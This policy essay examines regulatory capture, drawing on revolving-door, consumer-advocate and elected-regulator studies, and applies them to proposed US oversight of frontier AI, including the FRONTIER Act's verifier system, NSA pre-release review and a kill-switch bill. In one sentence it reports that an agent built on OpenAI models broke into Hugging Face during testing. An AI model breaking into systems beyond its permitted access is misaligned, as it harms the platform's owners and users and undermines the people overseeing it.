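An official who hopes for a job in the industry might win a particular firm's favour through leniency, or impress many firms through tough and skilful enforcement. Researchers have found evidence of both.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom leave for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. It links more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty, so examiners had little chance to pick out strong applications from a favoured firm.

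Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. This alone does not show that they were seeking jobs, because an examiner who admires a firm's work might both grant it more patents and later join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for leniency towards firms that might have hired the examiner but did not. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer. Examiners who left for law firms, unlike those who stayed at the patent office, also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Leniency towards future employers was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

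The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann say that examiners have less to gain from leaving than many other regulators do, so their results probably understate the problem elsewhere. They do not claim that anyone made an explicit deal.

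*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

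SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. Moving from the middle of the specialisation scale to its 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

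The study covers only cases the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who did a firm a favour by dropping an investigation. It also excludes rulemaking and senior officials. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) found the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

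The two studies may not contradict each other. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, including likely employers. deHaan and colleagues compared different lawyers, and the toughness they found was not specific to cases against a future employer. An official could be tough in general to gain a reputation and still go easy on one firm. Research on credit rating analysts fits this explanation. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, one study found that analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined. Another found much the same, but it also found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

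Firms' hiring patterns are also inconclusive. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after a large increase in the regulatory restrictions those firms faced. They may have wanted people who understood the new rules, people with friends at the agency, or both.

### What cooling-off periods would cost an AI agency

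A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for a fixed time. The patent study suggests that such a ban could protect an AI agency, because there are so few frontier developers that most of the agency's decisions would affect a company its officials might later work for. But neither study tested a ban. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not by themselves justify one, since it could discourage talented people from joining the agency and remove a reason to work hard there.

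Barring former agency staff from joining developers could make it much harder to recruit AI experts. Suppose a researcher could earn $800,000 a year at a developer or $200,000 at an agency. Three years at the agency would cost the researcher $1.8 million in lost pay. If a two-year ban then forced the researcher to take another $200,000 job, the total loss would rise to $3 million. The agency might end up with staff whom no developer wanted and who were less able to judge what developers told them.

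A narrower ban would restrict officials less. The agency could assign each official to one or two developers and, after the official leaves, apply the ban only to jobs at those developers. The official could still join another developer at once, and would have had little chance to do that developer a favour. This would not cover officials who write rules for the whole industry, for whom a longer ban makes more sense. It would also conflict with rotating staff between developers, because each rotation would add to the employers an official could not join.

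An agency could also back-check its own staff by having a second official repeat a random sample of model assessments. It could require officials to withdraw from a developer's case as soon as they discuss a job there. Neither measure would bar anyone from taking a job. But withdrawal would not stop officials from being lenient before any job talks began, and the patent study suggests such leniency is common.

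### Paying someone to argue for the public

Many American states have tried to give the public a stronger voice in electricity regulation by creating a consumer advocate, a public office independent of the state commission that regulates utilities. The commission periodically reviews each utility's prices and decides how much profit its shareholders may earn. The utility argues for a higher return, and the advocate argues for lower bills. Most states have such an office, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

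*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) examined utility price reviews across the United States from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower on average. That reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to other customers. Utilities had fewer reviews in these states, perhaps because they put off asking for price increases that an advocate would oppose.

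Legislatures had political reasons for creating advocates (Holburn and Vanden Bergh 2006), and a legislature that wanted an advocate might have wanted lower prices anyway. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for differences between states, including lasting ones they could not observe, but a change in a state's politics could still have produced both the advocate and the lower returns.

Lower returns are also an imperfect measure of the public interest, because a utility that earns too little may neglect its power lines. But there is some reason to think returns were too high. In *Regulated equity returns*, Rode and Fischbeck found that the gap between the returns regulators allowed and the return on a riskless investment grew over nearly four decades, and that standard financial models did not explain the gap. Advocates may have slowed this trend but did not stop it.

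Advocates for electricity customers can examine a utility's accounts and propose different rates. To do similar work in AI regulation, a public advocate would need a place at hearings, access to developers' test results, and staff who could interpret them. The advocate would also have to decide what the public wants, which is harder than arguing for lower bills when people disagree about how much risk to accept for better models.

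Legislators also need independent advice. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1974 until Republicans closed it in 1995. The office gave legislators a source of technical information other than the industry. Moran calls it a resounding success, but its effect on capture is hard to measure because it only gave advice.

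### Electing the regulator

Some states let voters choose their utility commissioners, while in others the governor or legislature appoints them. "Elected versus Appointed Regulators" (Besley and Coate, 2003) explains why this might matter. Suppose most voters want cheaper electricity but choose a governor based on schools and taxes. A governor who appoints a commissioner friendly to the utilities will lose few votes and may gain the utilities' support. When voters elect the commissioner, electricity prices are the main issue, so parties have a reason to nominate someone who favours consumers.

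Besley and Coate compared American states over several decades and found lower electricity prices where voters elected the regulators. *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* links elected commissioners to lower returns for utilities. As with consumer advocates, states chose whether to have elected regulators, so other political differences between states could explain part of the differences in prices and returns.

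The theory also weakens the argument that presidential control, which *Slaughter* extended, makes regulators answer to voters. People choose a president on dozens of issues, and a president who went easy on AI developers might lose few votes for it. Electing the regulator would separate AI from those other issues. States could elect regulators more easily than the federal government, which would need a constitutional amendment because the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers.

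Electing regulators might still work badly for AI. Voters see an electricity bill every month, but they cannot tell whether a regulator has tested a model properly until something goes wrong. The industry could also fund campaigns, and the sums that AI-funded groups spent on the 2026 midterms would have much more influence in a little-noticed race for a single commissioner.

### Can reviewers correct an agency that does nothing?

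Another safeguard is outside review of an agency's decisions, by OIRA in the White House before the agency issues a rule or by the courts afterwards.

Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argued in "Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction" (2013) that OIRA could help prevent capture. It reviews rules from many agencies, so no single industry dominates its work the way one might dominate a specialist agency's. It also applies cost-benefit analysis, which can expose a rule that helps a few firms at the public's expense. But OIRA reviews only the rules that agencies send it, so it has nothing to review if an industry persuades an agency not to write one. This makes the process better suited to stopping capture that creates entry barriers than capture that weakens regulation.

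Livermore and Revesz proposed that OIRA should also examine some refusals to act. Anyone can petition an agency to make a rule, and OIRA could review the agency's decision to reject a petition when the proposed rule appeared to have large net benefits. OIRA began a similar practice in 2001, when it sent "prompt letters" urging agencies to act, including one on labelling trans fats in food. The Food and Drug Administration required the labels in 2003, but it had proposed them in 1999 and might have finished the rule without the letter.

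Firms can influence the reviewers too. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the reviewers, but there was no such pattern when only public interest groups did. Businesses may have chosen to lobby on rules that were already likely to change, so the study does not prove that lobbying caused the changes. The finding still weakens the case for treating OIRA as a neutral check.

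Cost-benefit analysis is especially weak when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and could help prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can reliably distinguish a reduction of 0.05 points from one of 0.2, so the result would depend on who supplied the estimate, which would often be the developers.

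Courts seldom review an agency's failure to enforce the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they normally should not. They can review an agency's rejection of a petition to regulate, but with great deference to the agency. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that it had not given a valid reason. The agency formally found the gases dangerous in 2009, ten years after the petition and under a new president.

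A ten-year delay would make a rule on frontier models almost useless. A legislature could speed up judicial review by setting deadlines for the agency to answer petitions and, as far as the Constitution allows, by letting named groups sue without proving that the agency's inaction had harmed them personally. Even then, the agency would usually decide what the rule required.

### Comparing the safeguards

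The safeguards differ in how directly researchers have tested them, and most need an agency's decisions or staff to work on.

| Safeguard | Channel of influence addressed | Strength of evidence | Agency, legislature or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks for auditors | Firms choosing and paying those who check them | Strong: randomised experiment, though in one Indian state and lasting two years | Agency or other public body to assign auditors and act on their reports |
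| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job in the industry | Mixed on the problem; weak on the remedy | Neither in particular; a ban can cover officials, legislative staff or private auditors |
| Public advocates | One-sided argument and information | Moderate: comparisons of states over time | Agency with formal proceedings, and a legislature to fund the advocate |
| Elected regulators | Industry pressure on the politicians who appoint regulators | Moderate: comparisons of states that chose their own systems | Agency; at federal level, also a constitutional amendment |
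| Technical office for legislators | Reliance on industry for information | Weak: mainly historical example | Legislature |
| White House review | Rules that favour an industry at public expense | Weak, with signs of business influence on reviewers | Agency |
| Court review | Decisions without adequate reasons | Limited: individual cases, with little power over inaction | Agency |

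## How well would the proposed AI regulators resist capture?

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once factories could no longer choose and pay them. The most detailed federal proposal for frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would still let developers choose who assesses them. Its safeguards would instead require assessors to hold a government licence and send their findings straight to officials. Comparing this design with its rivals requires knowing who sets the standard, who measures, who pays, who can dismiss whom, who can stop a model and who can override that decision.

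### Who does what under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers, and those in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
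| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance with it every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

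The most expensive duty would fall only on the richest companies, so it would do little to keep out start-ups. The June draft had extended the IVO requirement to all "large" developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, so senators would have no chance to question the nominee about ties to developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. It suggests the difference is a drafting accident, because the June draft gave most of the job to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body.

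Two parts of the standard favour developers. The first is the adequacy test, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would often be the main source of the benefit estimate. A model with a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $40 billion, so it would pass if the IVO accepted an estimate of $50 billion in benefits.

The other is the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise but not set below 10^26, so only Congress could extend the law to models that used less computation. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below that level.

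The Under Secretary might also lack the means to check anyone's work. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which now gets $15 million, and let it pay experts above the normal civil-service scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The July bill has no equivalent. Its only fee covers the cost of registering developers.

### Following one bad result through the bill

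Suppose a very large developer has a new model that refuses to help build biological weapons, but an IVO discovers a simple way round the refusal. The developer would have several chances to limit the damage:

1. Before any testing, the developer picks its IVO from those with a licence. Each IVO proposes its own tests when it applies for the licence, so the developer can look for one whose methods it expects to pass.
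2. The IVO asks for access to the model and to internal records. The developer must provide it promptly but can impose "reasonable security protocols", which it might use to slow the work down. The IVO has to describe any important limits on its access in its report.
3. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer therefore cannot bury the final report, though it may have argued over earlier drafts.
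4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must receive the result within 30 days of the original report. The developer can reject the recommended fix without incurring the bill's penalties, which apply to failures such as denying access or not reporting.
5. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report, also within 30 days. It might remove too much by citing trade secrets or security. Federal and state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.
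6. If the IVO concludes that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The developer can argue that the weakness is real but the danger is not imminent.
7. The Secretary decides whether to restrict the model, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing the Under Secretary's agreement. The developer can lobby the Secretary, or ask the president to.

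An employee who knew that the developer had misled the IVO could report it confidentially but might lose their job. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft. This is a serious omission, because Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the problems with MCAS and kept quiet.

An initial order from the Secretary is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order then lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

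These deadlines leave little room for delay. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A Secretary sympathetic to the developer could therefore release the model from the order by missing a deadline.

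A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The bill has no similar route for someone who thinks the Secretary wrongly failed to act. The Secretary could ignore an IVO's referral without publishing reasons or reporting the refusal to Congress. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals would at least know about the referral, but they could not halt the model.

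The IVO supplies evidence but, unlike a bank supervisor that can act alone, cannot take a model off the market itself. A developer that wins over the Secretary can therefore keep its model on the market whatever the evidence shows.

The bill would do more to restrain a Secretary who wanted to punish a company. No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the public would see final orders. But officials might avoid these limits by citing another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. The restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have kept them in place for the whole period. The courts could not have reviewed that order unless Anthropic raised a constitutional claim.

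### What would keep a verifier honest?

The licence is the bill's main protection against a lenient IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model that the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. An IVO with doubts about a model would thus have a reason to put them in writing.

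An independent verification organisation (IVO) has less reason to report honestly the more money it would lose by doing so. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $5 million a year, and the IVO expects to keep the contract for five more years unless it reports a serious weakness and is replaced. An honest report would cost it $25 million. If it hides the weakness and the government finds out, it loses its licence and $100 million of future business from all its clients. Honest reporting is then the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure is more than one in four.

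The Under Secretary could raise the chance of exposure by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated auditors' readings. But these checks would be optional, and the office might be too poor to order many. If the government assigned IVOs, an IVO would not lose its contract for reporting honestly, so even a small chance of exposure would be enough to deter false reports.

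The payment of IVOs is another weakness. For the yearly compliance audits of large developers, the bill prohibits fees that depend on the result and any financial interest between developer and auditor. It has no such rules for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. A good Under Secretary could require fixed fees and rotation, but developers could oppose this during the public comment period.

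The threat to revoke a licence would also be weak if there were only two or three IVOs, because losing one might leave a developer without an assessor. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The office works for Congress, so neither the Secretary nor the president could suppress an embarrassing report, but Congress would still have to act on it.

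IVOs would face little legal liability if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without some such protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection also removes a reason to be careful, which makes the licence even more important.

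### Trahan's November changes

Under the July bill, when a weakness is serious but not imminent, the IVO can recommend a fix but nobody can order one. The revisions Lori Trahan outlined on 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast reported. They would also expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues add that developers would face disclosure and audit duties when they use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

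In the example, officials could then make the developer close the loophole after step 4. The revised bill would also leave stricter state laws in force, so a developer that had won over the Commerce Department might still have to meet Illinois's requirements. But developers would have more reason to influence officials with more power, and the new office would still answer to the Secretary and the president. Trahan had not published the full text of her revisions by late November, so it is unclear whether developers would still choose their IVOs.

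### Putting the government in charge

Several other proposals would rely less on private verifiers. They divide the main jobs as follows:

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who measures, and who pays | Who can stop a model | Who can dismiss or override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary, who also approves each IVO's methods | IVO chosen by the developer, which would presumably pay | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Secretary can overrule the Under Secretary; courts can overturn final orders |
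| Gottheimer's review | Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | NSA, at public expense | NSA, unless the government misses its deadline | President |
| Cabinet-level or new expert agency | The agency, under a statute | The agency; Congress decides the funding | The agency, if Congress allows it | President |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress | Government test facilities; funding unsettled | Federal inspectors | Congress, when it grants or renews a large company's charter |
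| Self-regulator like FINRA | Industry body | Industry body, paid by its members | Industry body, if members or a statute allow it | A supervising agency, if there is one |

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could extend its review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

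With the NSA as reviewer, a developer could not choose a friendlier one, and the agency would not depend on the developer for fees. It already has hacking experts and staff with security clearances, which Gottheimer says outside testers lack. But it also conducts its own hacking operations, so it may have reasons to value the capabilities it is supposed to restrain. Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to notice if the agency were lenient.

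The deadline is the weakest part, because the developer can release the model if the government does not finish its review in time. A developer that expected a bad result would gain from a slow review, and its allies in Congress could help by keeping the reviewers short of staff. Barring release until the review was complete would reverse that incentive, but a slow or hostile agency could then hold back a safe model for months.

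Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It is more a way to stop a model than to assess one. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

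Senator Bernie Sanders favours a cabinet-level agency. Its head would need Senate confirmation and would not report to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists partly to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, shows why that separation is useful. But the president can still fire a cabinet member, so a developer with good access to the White House would have about as much influence over this agency as over the Commerce Department.

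Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with a wider remit. It would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They think rules for a few frontier developers alone would be incomplete, because AI companies also depend on markets such as cloud computing, search and app stores that Congress has never properly regulated.

An agency that regulated many industries would be harder for three or four developers to dominate. It would also hear grievances from publishers, app makers and cloud customers. But Google, Microsoft and Meta operate in several of these markets, so the agency would deal with the same powerful companies repeatedly. They might accept a strict safety rule in exchange for leniency on competition, and anyone monitoring only the safety rules would not notice the trade.

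Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework would give Congress a continuing role. AI companies would need a federal charter and have to renew it every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, companies could not release a high-risk system until it had undergone tests at an isolated government site, and inspectors could shut systems down in an emergency. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both.

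Veto points would work against an established developer whenever its charter came up for renewal. In the earlier example of three veto players who cost 10, 20 and 40 to win over, the developer would have to spend 70 to renew. But a new rival that had grown past $1 billion would also need approval, and the established developer could block it by winning over the cheapest veto player for 10, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board needed a majority of its members to turn an airline away. The plan therefore protects well against an incumbent that wants to avoid scrutiny, but very poorly against one that wants to keep out competitors.

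### Letting the industry police itself

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that AI should have a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. The brokers are its members, and their fees help fund it. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

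A self-regulator can pay industry salaries and change its rules quickly, and both are advantages in AI. Its members also have a reason to punish a reckless competitor if the public would blame them all for an accident, but they have no such reason to punish a practice they share.

FINRA is less independent of government than the phrase "self-regulation" suggests. It enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves those rules and reviews its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the case. AI has no body of federal law like the securities statutes, and no agency like the SEC. A FINRA for AI would need both, so it could not replace a public regulator.

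Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that the model works well even in finance. It finds little evidence that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, despite the SEC's support, and warns that an AI version without a public agency behind it would be even weaker. The group's conclusion suits its mission, and weak policing could have causes other than capture. But the small number of leading AI companies supports its warning. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can expect to control it. An AI body might have six important members, and each would know that a company it voted to punish could be judging it a year later.

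The same few members could also write rules that raise costs for newcomers. Established brokers can try this through FINRA, but they have to get their proposals past the SEC.

### What the states are building

New York has placed its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers and has experience examining reluctant companies. But the RAISE Act no longer bans the release of unsafe models, so the office will depend mainly on what developers publish and report. Companies have less reason to capture it because, like the UK's AI Security Institute, it has limited powers.

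California's SB 813 will have the state designate and oversee the private organisations that verify AI risks. Connecticut has a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers. Virginia considered a licensing system, but its legislature chose a study instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 but will not license the auditors.

A state whose own constitution allows it could still give an AI regulator a fixed term and protection from dismissal by the governor. Congress lost this option in *Slaughter*, but that decision concerns the president's power under the federal Constitution. No state has yet given a frontier AI regulator these protections. Such a regulator could lose much of its work if Congress passed the preemption clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

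### Does *Slaughter* strengthen the case for private verifiers?

*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that licensed private verifiers would be harder for the president to control than a federal regulator. The president can now dismiss the head of a federal regulator at will, but cannot dismiss the head of a private verifier. Officials would periodically decide whether to grant or renew a verifier's licence, but would not direct its daily work. Verifiers could also inform the public. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, outsiders had to choose between official claims based on secret evidence and the company's rebuttal. A verifier's report would have given them another account.

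Giving verifiers long contracts could help people who want strict rules as well as those who fear government interference. Wilf-Townsend says the industry's future structure is hard to predict, but that a few "national champions" could dominate it and a president might protect them in return for favours. A verifier with a long contract would be harder to draw into such a deal. He does not think verifiers can or should be fully independent of government, and he accepts that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency.

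Freedman goes further in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He thinks the independence of federal agencies was always partly an illusion, and that Congress should protect factual findings rather than officials. Private verifiers would measure what models can do, and elected governments would decide how to respond. If several bodies could see the findings, no administration could suppress them.

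The FRONTIER Act would achieve only part of this separation. The official who licenses the IVOs would serve under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. That official could reject an applicant for lacking "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and an unfriendly administration might apply the phrase strictly to a verifier it disliked. But regulations would set out the grounds for revoking a licence, so the administration would need a reason that it might have to defend in court. A verifier would therefore have more protection than a commissioner, who can be dismissed for no reason.

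CAISI, which Freedman wants to set the measurement standards, also answers to the Commerce Secretary. A House Science Committee text (2026) would have the Secretary appoint the director of a federal AI security centre. A commenter on Freedman's article asked what would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. Nothing in the July bill would compel it to, though it could not easily deny that the measurement existed.

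*Slaughter* also did nothing to make verifiers more independent of developers. A lack of independence contributed to the failure of credit ratings before 2008. Banks that created mortgage securities chose which agency would rate them and paid its fee. Top ratings were valuable because government rules let financial firms hold less capital against highly rated securities. The federal commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

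The rating agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, so payment by issuers does not explain every bad rating. But IVOs would closely resemble them, since in both cases a private firm chosen by the company it judges gives an opinion that public rules rely on. An AI verifier might be even harder to check, because investors eventually learn whether a mortgage has defaulted, while a poorly protected model may cause no visible harm for years.

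The response to the crisis was also discouraging. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment to have a public board assign a rating agency to each new security, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors. The final law instead required a study and left the decision to the SEC, which did not adopt the system. Issuers continued to choose their own rating agencies, even though legislators had identified the conflict of interest and a plausible remedy at a time when the public was furious with the industry.

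Sacks questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit group that tests frontier models, after Amodei named it as a possible evaluator. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the conflict of interest that ruined the credit ratings. But it has used free model access and computing credits from developers, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

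These ties make influence possible but don't show that it happened. They would also be hard to avoid, since most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked at a developer or alongside its staff. METR's reliance on voluntary access may be a more serious weakness, because a company can exclude it after an unwelcome report. That gives the company leverage even if it pays METR nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a legal right of access while the developer retained it. Repeating a sample of METR's tests with evaluators who lack these ties, such as NSA staff, would be a better check on bias than either side's accusations.

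The supporters of private verification have interests of their own. Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that says it "developed and championed" the IVO model. Fathom would gain influence if Congress adopted it. Still, Fathom does not simply speak for developers. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Fathom (2026) asked for stronger government powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent, which Trahan's revisions would provide. But Freedman overstates how widely states have adopted the model by counting Virginia among those that have established it.

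Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the related idea of a "regulatory market" with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Freedman reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved towards independent verification. OpenAI's June plan also calls for a stronger CAISI and the preemption of state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Developers may support verification because they think it will make AI safer, or because they expect a verifier to be easier to deal with than an inspector. The second explanation would be much less convincing if they also supported having the government assign the verifier and a common fund pay it.
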